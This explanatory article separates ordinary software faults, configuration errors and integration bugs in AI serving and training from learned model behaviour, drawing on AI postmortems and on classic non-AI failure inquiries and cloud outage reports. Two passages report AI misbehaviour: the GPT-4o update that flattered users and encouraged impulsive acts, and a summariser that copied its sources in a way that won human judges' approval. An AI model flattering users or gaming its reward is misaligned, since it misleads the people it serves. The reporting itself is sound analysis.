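# Ordinary Software Faults, Configuration Errors and Integration Bugs Behind AI Incidents

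## What counts as an ordinary software fault in an AI system

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a trained model and a great deal of conventional software. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same from one request to the next. The software receives a user's message, prepares it, runs the calculation on specialised chips and returns the answer. Engineers call this software and the hardware it runs on the serving stack. When the system produces a wrong, strange or harmful answer, the cause may be the weights, but it may also be a line of code, a setting, a defective chip or a mistake in the program that carried out the training. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* goes further and says that most of what goes wrong in large machine-learning systems is "basic, not subtle".

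Engineers distinguish a defect from its effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the cause. The fault may be a bad line of code, a broken component, or an error in the configuration, the settings that change how a system behaves without any change to its code. A latent fault has no effect until some other change activates it.

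### The path of a request

When a person sends a message to a chatbot, a program called a router picks one of many servers to handle it. The servers use different chips, and operators set some of them up for unusually long conversations, so a mistake in the routing code or its settings can send a request to the wrong sort of server. This happened in August 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic published a postmortem, a written account of what happened in an incident, why, and what will change. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how some requests went to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the answers got worse. The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour.

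Users in that episode got poorer answers and no warning. This is a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and reports no error while its output is wrong or worse. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and would call the August case "unsignaled".) A different routing mistake at the same company caused a loud failure. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), a misconfigured network dropped traffic for 78 minutes one December afternoon, and requests did not complete. Engineers reversed the setting within that time, whereas the August misrouting began on 5 August and the fix went out on 4 September.

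Once the request is assigned to a server, a program called the harness builds the text that the model will read. The harness also keeps the conversation history and runs any tools the model can use. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is usually hidden from the user, followed by the earlier turns and the new question. The model retains only its weights between requests, so it can't use anything the harness leaves out. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that this made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive.

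The assembled conversation still has to be in the exact format the model was trained on. A chat template puts it in that format, using special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the template omits or duplicates a marker, the result looks much the same to a person but matches nothing in the training data. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a fixed table to convert each one to a number. A server that loads the table for a different version of the model will feed it the wrong numbers, and if only a few entries differ, only some conversations will be affected.

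The chip then combines the tokens with the weights in billions of multiplications. To save memory and time, operators often store a model's numbers with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. This is called quantization. It is a deliberate choice, but a setting that loads a coarser version than the engineers intended is a fault. So is a mismatch of precision within one calculation. Anthropic found that some of its operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, that they identified different tokens as the most probable, and that the best candidate was sometimes dropped as a result. A defective chip can also return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

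The model's arithmetic produces a score for every token in the table. Conventional code, outside the weights, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to the power of its score divided by a setting called the temperature. If two tokens score 5 and 3, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, but only about 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2. One mistyped setting can therefore make a model markedly more erratic with no change to its weights. The code usually also discards the least probable tokens before the draw. Anthropic's engineers rewrote this code in August 2025 and removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had been hiding a separate defect in a compiler (the program that translates engineers' code into instructions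 for the chip), and the defect then sometimes caused the code to return completely wrong candidates. Each chosen token joins the input for the next, so a bad draw early in an answer can affect everything after it.

Filters may check both the question and the answer against the operator's rules before the answer is returned. Someone can set a filter's threshold too high or too low, or connect the filter to one product and forget another. A user who gets a refusal has little way to tell whether it came from the filter or the model's training. The software then displays the answer or acts on it. Display code can cut an answer short or garble it. In an agent, a system that carries out tasks, the harness reads part of the model's output as a command, and a fault in the harness can make it run the command in the wrong folder or with wider permissions than anyone intended.

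### The path of a training run

Training is also carried out by a program, whose faults occur mainly in the data, the reward and the update rule. For a chatbot, much of the data consists of pairs of answers, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Loading code that swaps the preferred and rejected answers would teach the model the opposite of what people wanted. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes responses and a scoring function, often a second model trained on such preferences, gives each response a numerical score called the reward. The update rule then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A wrong sign or a misplaced factor in the reward or the update rule does not stop the run, so the program keeps adjusting the weights in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. The resulting errors are present on every server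 that runs the finished model, even if the server's own software works correctly.

A model can prefer bad answers because of its training data, though, even when its code is correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) describes reversed preference labels as "ubiquitous" in human feedback collection. In the experiments of *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training a scoring model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains.

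Some faults exist only in the combination of training and serving. Training–serving skew is a difference, caused by the pipeline, between the data or processing used in training and in deployment. With the mismatched chat template, for example, the training and serving programs may each pass their own tests even though they format conversations differently.

### Three cases and a test

What a chatbot writes or does can go wrong in three ways. The weights may be sound, but the code, settings or hardware around them may be faulty. A coding error in training may have shaped the weights, so its effects remain after training ends. Or the failure may be learned behaviour, which comes from the weights even though all the training and serving code worked as specified.

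One working test for telling a software fault from learned behaviour is whether the engineers, if shown the code or setting in question, would say it did what they meant. The test is about the code because nobody wanted the outcome in any of the three cases. The Claude Code bug was a software fault because the engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, and the program cleared it on every turn. A reward with the wrong sign also counts as a software fault. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a reorganisation of the code reversed the reward, and that the model learned to write the kind of text people had rated lowest.

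The same researchers had a second disappointing result, but by the same test it was learned behaviour from a badly chosen reward, not an ordinary software fault. They trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human judgments about which of several summaries was best. The model mostly copied, taking 98% of its sentences whole from the source on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. Yet the human judges preferred its summaries to reference summaries written by people, by 84% to 16% and 96% to 4% respectively. The researchers suggest that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and that the judges were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They also suggest that judges could work faster by checking mainly whether a sentence appeared in the source. Either way, the reward measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The code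 computed that reward correctly, and if shown the code, the researchers would have said that it did what they meant.

Prompt edits are harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of the assistant's messages. The line took effect as written, and a later evaluation showed a 3% drop in quality. By the test, there was no coding error. The weights had not changed either, and removing the line removed the harm. Avižienis and colleagues would still call it a fault, because their scheme includes deliberate faults, which arise from bad decisions and which people often recognise only after something has failed. That wider usage is reasonable, and it also covers the summariser's reward. The narrower test is useful because it separates defects that a reviewer could find by comparing the code with its purpose from defects that can be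 found only by measuring the system's behaviour. The prompt line is the second kind, even though engineers can remove it as easily as any wrong setting.

### The GPT-4o flattery update

The best-known contrast to an ordinary software fault is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed this behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May.

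OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update with several reward signals, and that their relative weighting shapes the result. The update it discusses combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

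On this account, all the code did what it was meant to do, including the new signal, which engineers intended to reward thumbs-up ratings. The update was therefore a case of learned behaviour, although it closely resembles an integration bug, in which parts that work separately fail together. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) compared the account to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". However, the account is OpenAI's own, and an outsider could not easily rule out a mistake in the code that combined the signals.

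The company's checks did not stop the release because OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the user trial results. The trial resembled a canary release, in which software teams send a change to a small share of traffic first to catch harm before everyone gets it. This limits the blast radius, the number of users or machines that a fault can reach before someone stops it. But the precaution works only if the harm shows up in the measurements, and a user trial can miss flattery because it tends to please the people who receive it.

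By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the line matters, and why it blurs

| Case | Did the code or setting do what its authors meant? | Where the trouble sat | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
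| Claude Code's discarded reasoning | No | Harness | Corrected code, same weights |
| Reward with reversed sign | No | Weights | Corrected code and a new training run |
| Length limit in a system prompt | Yes | System prompt | Removal of one line, same weights |
| Copying summariser | Yes | Weights | Better judgments from people, then new training |
| GPT-4o flattery update | Yes, on OpenAI's account | Weights | A return to older weights; for a better model, new rewards and tests |

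When the weights are sound and the fault is in the system around them, the people who run the servers can repair it, and a rollback restores exactly the model that users had before. The repair may take only hours once someone has found the cause. A coding error in training may take a minute to correct, but the correction does not change the weights that the program has already produced. With learned behaviour, there may be no line of code to correct. Researchers have to choose different data, a different reward or a different test, and they cannot be sure that the choice will work. OpenAI's rollback was enough for the emergency because an earlier, less flattering model existed, but it would not have helped against a behaviour that every earlier version shared.

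Working out whether the infrastructure, the model or its data caused a drop in quality can be harder than fixing it. In an October 2021 talk, *SRE for ML*, Todd Underwood, then a director at Google in charge of reliability engineering for machine learning, listed a "fuzzy demarcation" between his engineers and the teams that built the models among the challenges of more than ten years' work (Underwood, 2021). His slides give two answers to the question of who should handle quality problems, and he labels both obvious. One is the model developers, because they know what the model is for. The other is the reliability engineers, because once a model is stable, the cause is often a stalled pipeline, a shortage of resources or a serving configuration. Underwood called the matter "unsolved". He gave no figure for how often such faults are the cause, so his remark is an experienced engineer's impression.

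An ordinary software fault could produce the same symptoms as a badly chosen reward. McGlohon (2021) describes what happens when a machine-learning pipeline without safeguards has a fault. Bad models or no new models reach the servers, the answers get worse, and users eventually lose trust. Underwood (2021) adds that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public notices many incidents first. A capable model can also mask a fault. Anthropic said its own evaluations failed in August 2025 partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. One of the defects also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

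The test also depends on knowing what the engineers intended, and outsiders seldom know. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster, but later called this the wrong tradeoff and reversed it. That change overlapped with the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and the prompt line followed in April. The bug was a mistake in the code, while the other two changes were deliberate. Each reached different users on a different schedule, and the combined effect looked to the company like broad, inconsistent degradation.

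## Official inquiries before chatbots: Knight Capital and Ariane 5

After a very large loss, official investigators sometimes read the code and internal records and question the engineers, so outsiders can learn what the engineers intended. Inquiries into the trading firm Knight Capital, the European rocket Ariane 5 and an American Mars probe explain how ordinary software faults arise and why nobody stops them in time. None of these systems used machine learning, so learned behaviour cannot have contributed to the failures.

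### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Its findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), trace the fault back to 2003.

The accident centred on an order router called SMARS. Other Knight systems passed it a customer's order, known as the parent order, and SMARS sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares the child orders had traded and stopped the function once the parent order was complete.

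Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop. Nobody retested the function, and the fault had no effect for seven years because no orders reached it.

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg in the router. Knight reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order, that had once switched Power Peg on, so that a "yes" would now run the new code. This was safe only if Knight deleted the old function everywhere, because older versions of the software would still respond to a "yes" by running Power Peg.

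From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed. The exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the staged installation gave Knight little chance to see how the servers would handle the new orders.

The first warnings were automatic e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff from about 8:01 that morning, in response to customer orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them on arrival. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

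Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession with no regard to how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems did register that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is an average of roughly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares for each customer order. (The order gives 4 million as the number of trades, and the press release from the SEC (2013) gives it as the number of orders sent.)

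Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which it had built up in 45 minutes. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

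Knight's engineers tried to find the cause while the router was still trading, and the firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those servers also started running Power Peg. A rollback is usually the safest response to a bad release, but this one made things worse because incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning.

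Knight had some safeguards, but they could not stop the router. The unexplained trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which the firm had not connected to any control that blocked orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident, and that a retest in 2005 could have found the disabled counter. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

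An earlier mistake had given the firm a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. The firm changed the system involved and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 accident, though the blogger jrvarma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, doubts that all the missing controls on the regulator's list belong there.

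### Ariane 5, 4 June 1996

Power Peg was already defective when it ran, whereas the code that brought down the first Ariane 5 rocket had never caused such a failure on its predecessor, Ariane 4. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the new rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent nine-member board led by Jacques-Louis Lions of the French Academy of Sciences. The board reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

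The failure began in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer uses these measurements to steer. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Before launch, the unit aligns itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so it is meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it nevertheless ran for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that if the countdown halted in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the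 feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

Ariane 5 took a different path from Ariane 4 and built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The alignment calculation used a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on that speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, the value was too large to convert, and the computer raised an error.

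An analysis had found seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way, and the programmers had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80%, and because they reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code did not include the reasoning for leaving the variables unprotected, which made the assumption hard for an outside reviewer to find.

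The rocket could have survived an error in a useless calculation, but the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The designers were thinking of random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. The backup was running the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, swinging the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, which tore the boosters loose. The self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket, as designed.

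Ariane 5 is a hard case for the working test of a software fault, because the engineers deliberately omitted the protection and chose the shutdown. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson argues that in most of the five losses she examines, including Ariane 5, the parts met their specifications but the combination was disastrous. But the Ariane engineers never meant the value to overflow, and a reviewer comparing the code with the new trajectory could have shown them that it would. It seems fair to call this a software fault if the code's purpose includes working on the rocket it is meant to fly on.

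Testing could also have exposed the Ariane 5 fault. The project had planned to include the real inertial reference units in its full flight simulations but decided against this in 1992, partly because engineers considered the units fully qualified by their own tests, none of which used the Ariane 5 trajectory. The test signals also could not match the precision of the real sensors. The inquiry board accepted that these reasons were technically valid but thought it better to give up some accuracy and test the whole system. After the accident, simulations with the unit's software and the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

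### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

A fault can also lie between two programs that each calculate correctly. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its spinning flywheels, and ground software reported the effect of each firing to the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the ground software gave these figures in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The file held valid numbers, and a program reading them could not detect the wrong unit.

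The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, so the errors accumulated. The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars and needed to stay at least 80 kilometres up to survive. Later estimates put its closest approach at 57 kilometres. The navigators had noticed a problem in April, within a week of starting to use the files, but they tried to resolve it by e-mail instead of through the project's formal reporting procedure. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, as saying, "The problem here was not the error." He blamed the failure to check the system from end to end.

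The investigation board traced the loss to the failure to use metric units. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, report the developers' account of how the error arose. The software came from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, and the original equation included the conversion, but the factor was buried in the equation with no clear comment. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the programmers had to use a new equation, and they left out the conversion without realising it had been there.

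### Old code in new surroundings

Each piece of software was harmless as long as the conditions around it stayed the same. Power Peg did no damage while nobody set its flag, the alignment code was safe on a rocket that gained horizontal speed slowly, and the orbiter's navigation software gave good results if its input was in newton-seconds. In each case somebody changed the conditions without checking whether the older code still worked. Strictly speaking, only Power Peg was dormant code. The alignment software ran on every flight, though its fault was latent.

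A good record can make such faults harder to find. Ariane 4's success was one reason to trust the guidance units on Ariane 5. The Leveson study describes a similar judgment behind the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999. The programme office had decided that the flight software was "mature, stable" and that its limited staff should concentrate on hardware. The manufacturer had found one of the software's filters unnecessary but kept it for "consistency". An engineer entered a wrong constant for the filter, the rocket lost control of its roll, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit.

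Deleting unused code seems an obvious way to prevent such failures, but it can also cause them. The board chaired by Lions recommended that no software function run in flight unless needed. The Knight accident, however, followed an attempt to remove Power Peg that reached only seven of eight servers. Anthropic's removal of its old workaround in August 2025 caused harm in a similar way.

Leveson and Weiss put more weight on records. They want engineers to write down why software works as it does and what it assumes about its surroundings, so that anyone who reuses it can check those assumptions. They would also rather reuse the specification than the code, because rewriting code costs little compared with proving that old code is safe in a new setting. Their evidence is experience with an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a case study of small experimental satellites. It suggests that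 the method is workable but gives no estimate of how many accidents it would prevent.

### What an inquiry can establish

The Ariane inquiry shows how strong the evidence can be. Wreckage fell over about 12 square kilometres of mostly swamp and savanna, but searchers recovered both guidance units. Only the first unit to fail could transmit its error data to the ground, so investigators had to read the other's memory directly. They compared it with the code and reproduced the failure by simulation. The board said its chain of events was established "beyond reasonable doubt".

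The SEC can demand documents and take testimony under oath. Its Knight findings include internal account limits, the minute at which the warning e-mails began, and the firm's intention to delete Power Peg. However, the findings come from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them, so no court tested them.

An inquiry's purpose also limits what it finds. The SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken a rule on market access, so it concentrated on missing controls and did not explain why the technician missed the eighth server. NASA's board had to report quickly because another spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, was due to land three weeks later. It also defined "root cause" as the first event in the chain that people could have controlled through policy, practice or procedure. This definition helps an agency prevent a repeat, but it leaves open how far back investigators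 should look. Leveson complains that several accident boards blamed software without examining in any depth how developers came to make the errors.

The inquiries prove that a small, findable mistake can get past experienced engineers and cause an enormous loss, but even a perfect inquiry cannot show how often such faults occur. Governments and regulators investigate the disasters, and hardly anyone investigates a forgotten function that never runs or a unit error that a colleague corrects before launch. Nobody can work out the chance that old code will cause an accident without knowing how many firms have it on their servers. A NASA (2024) list of 55 significant software incidents between 1962 and 2023 has the same limitation, since it contains only cases that somebody judged significant.

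### What carries over to AI systems

The comparison with AI applies mainly to the software around the model. A company that serves a chatbot also runs routers, sets flags and installs new code on many servers, so it can miss a server or reuse a setting that some code still interprets the old way. It can also reactivate something it had retired, as xAI did in 2025 with old instructions for its chatbot Grok. A mismatched tokenizer resembles the Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error, because the model receives valid numbers that mean something else.

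Faults are harder to detect in a chatbot. If a customer orders 500 shares, the router should buy 500, so a simple comparison of orders in and orders out would have revealed Knight's problem quickly. No similar count can measure the quality of an answer. Investigators could also rerun the Ariane software and get the same failure, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time.

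The advice to write down every assumption is also less useful for a trained model. The orbiter's engineers could have looked up the required unit in a document. Engineers can record a model's chat template and tokenizer version, but nobody wrote the weights by hand or has a full list of what they depend on. Engineers discover some of those dependencies only when a change in the surrounding software makes the model's answers worse.

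## Root-cause reports on updates sent to every machine at once

Knight Capital's accident began when a release missed one server out of eight. Many technology companies have automated their releases, and their tools can send a change, including a faulty one, to every machine within minutes or even seconds. Faulty changes spread this way at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, at Google Cloud in June 2025 and at the network company Cloudflare in November 2025. Each company published a technical account of its failure. These accounts are weaker evidence than an independent inquiry because each company chose what to report. But CrowdStrike included the memory contents of a crashed machine and Cloudflare included the faulty database query, so other engineers can follow the reasoning.

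### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs inside the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. New versions go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of matching rules so that Falcon can recognise new methods of attack without a code change. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data. They are separate from Falcon's machine-learning models.

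The fault dates from February 2024, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type defined 21 input fields, but the code that passed data to the rule engine supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the engine never needed to read that field. The testers' hand-picked test rules also had a wildcard there.

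On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program compared the new rules with the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' machines, the engine tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20 without checking that the entry existed. It treated whatever came next in memory as an address, the address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

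CrowdStrike's analysis does not give the number of machines affected. The usual figure of over 8.5 million comes from press reports such as Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the machines kept restarting and crashing. A machine in that state may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file, so people had to repair many of them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows machines online was over 97% of the previous week's level on 24 July and about 99% of the level in the week before the accident on 29 July. A variation of about 1% is normal.

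The missing safeguards were not difficult to build. On the day of the accident, CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a check that compares the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code, and it was in use eight days later. The company also began releasing rule files in stages and gave customers some control over when they receive them.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google released its faulty code in stages, but the faulty part never ran during the release. The code was for Service Control, a program that checks every request customers' software makes to Google's cloud services, to see whether the customer has permission and is within its usage limits. On 29 May 2025 Google added new checks on those limits and installed the code one region at a time. The new code would run only after a certain kind of change to the policy data, and nobody made such a change during the release.

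Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Usage limits apply worldwide, so the database copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control's new code then tried to use a missing value, and the service repeatedly crashed and restarted around the world.

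Google had built an off-switch, which it calls a red button, for this code. But it had not made the code handle a missing value or put it behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until engineers turn it on for one region or project at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before customers saw it.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The off-switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. But in the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. A random delay before each retry would have spread the load. Google's public status page had also failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

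### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

The program that failed at Cloudflare was loading data for a machine-learning model. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and its Bot Management product uses the model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Website owners can use the scores to block bots. A "feature file" lists the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

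At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. Users could already access these tables but had not seen them in their listings. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database. After the change, it returned the columns of the underlying table with the same name in addition to the usual ones, which filled the file with duplicate rows.

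The program that routes traffic reserves memory for the features in advance, to save time, and so has a fixed limit of 200. The model was using about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, the loading code did not handle the error, and the program stopped. Visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages. (The published figures do not quite fit together. Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, but twice 60 is 120, which is still well under 200.)

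The failure was an ordinary software fault, in which a query did not return each column once as the engineers intended. The model's weights were sound, and a plain list of blocked addresses would have caused the same crash if it had been too long for the memory set aside for it. Machine learning did contribute indirectly, because the detector constantly needed fresh inputs and Cloudflare had therefore built a channel that sent a new file to every machine every few minutes.

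The same file also caused a silent failure. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its routing program, and only the new version crashed. The old version reported no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people.

An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, but the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They spent most of that time diagnosing the problem. The permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so at first the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down. After identifying the file, the engineers restored an older version, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

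### Blast radius and its arithmetic

The CrowdStrike rule file, the Google policy record and the Cloudflare feature file were all data. All three companies had careful procedures for releasing code, but they sent this data everywhere at once, even though bad data can crash a program just as bad code can.

Blast radius counts only the users or machines that a fault reaches, but the total harm also depends on how long the fault lasts. A fuller measure multiplies reach by the time engineers take to detect and reverse the fault. Suppose a company sends a faulty update to all of its million machines, and its engineers need an hour to notice and undo the fault. The company loses a million machine-hours. Now suppose it sends the update to 1% of its machines for the first hour, 10% for the second and all of them from the third hour on. If the engineers again need an hour, the fault reaches only the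 first 10,000 machines.

| Release plan | Time to detect and reverse | Machine-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| All machines at once | 1 hour | 1,000,000 |
| 1%, then 10%, then all | 1 hour | 10,000 |
| All machines at once | 3 hours | 3,000,000 |
| 1%, then 10%, then all | 3 hours | 1,110,000 |
| 1%, then 10%, then all, but the fault takes effect only after the release is complete | 3 hours from that point | 3,000,000 |

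Releasing an update in stages cuts the loss to a hundredth if engineers detect the fault quickly, but prevents less than two-thirds of it if detection is slow, because the update reaches everyone while they are still looking for the problem. Each stage has to last longer than it takes to notice the fault. A small first group may also slow detection in practice, since it produces fewer complaints.

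A staged release would probably have revealed CrowdStrike's fault quickly, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a notice of the relevant kind. A first group of 1% of the machines that crashed would have contained about 85,000. Google's code release matches the last row of the table, because the fault took effect two weeks after the release began. Google has promised to copy global data in steps in future, with time to check it along the way.

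### The outages of November 2026

A staged release also failed to prevent an outage at Microsoft. On 12 November 2026, Outlook email and related Microsoft services failed worldwide for almost 24 hours because of a defect in a fix for the gateway servers that handle users' connections. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft had installed the fix worldwide over several weeks from July and had seen no problems. Its load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

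Microsoft's post-incident report (2026) says three conditions together triggered the defect: reduced capacity from planned maintenance, a shift of Microsoft Teams traffic to these gateways, and peak hours in North America. Four days earlier, a Microsoft executive had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue. As servers stopped responding, the system moved their users to the remaining servers, which then failed too. According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, this took less than two hours, and the barriers meant to contain a failure within one part of the gateway did not work.

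Reversing the change was also slow. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes Microsoft as saying that its normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update, and waiting traffic overloaded the servers as soon as they came back. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones. These would limit how far a fault spreads, even if it were triggered months after release.

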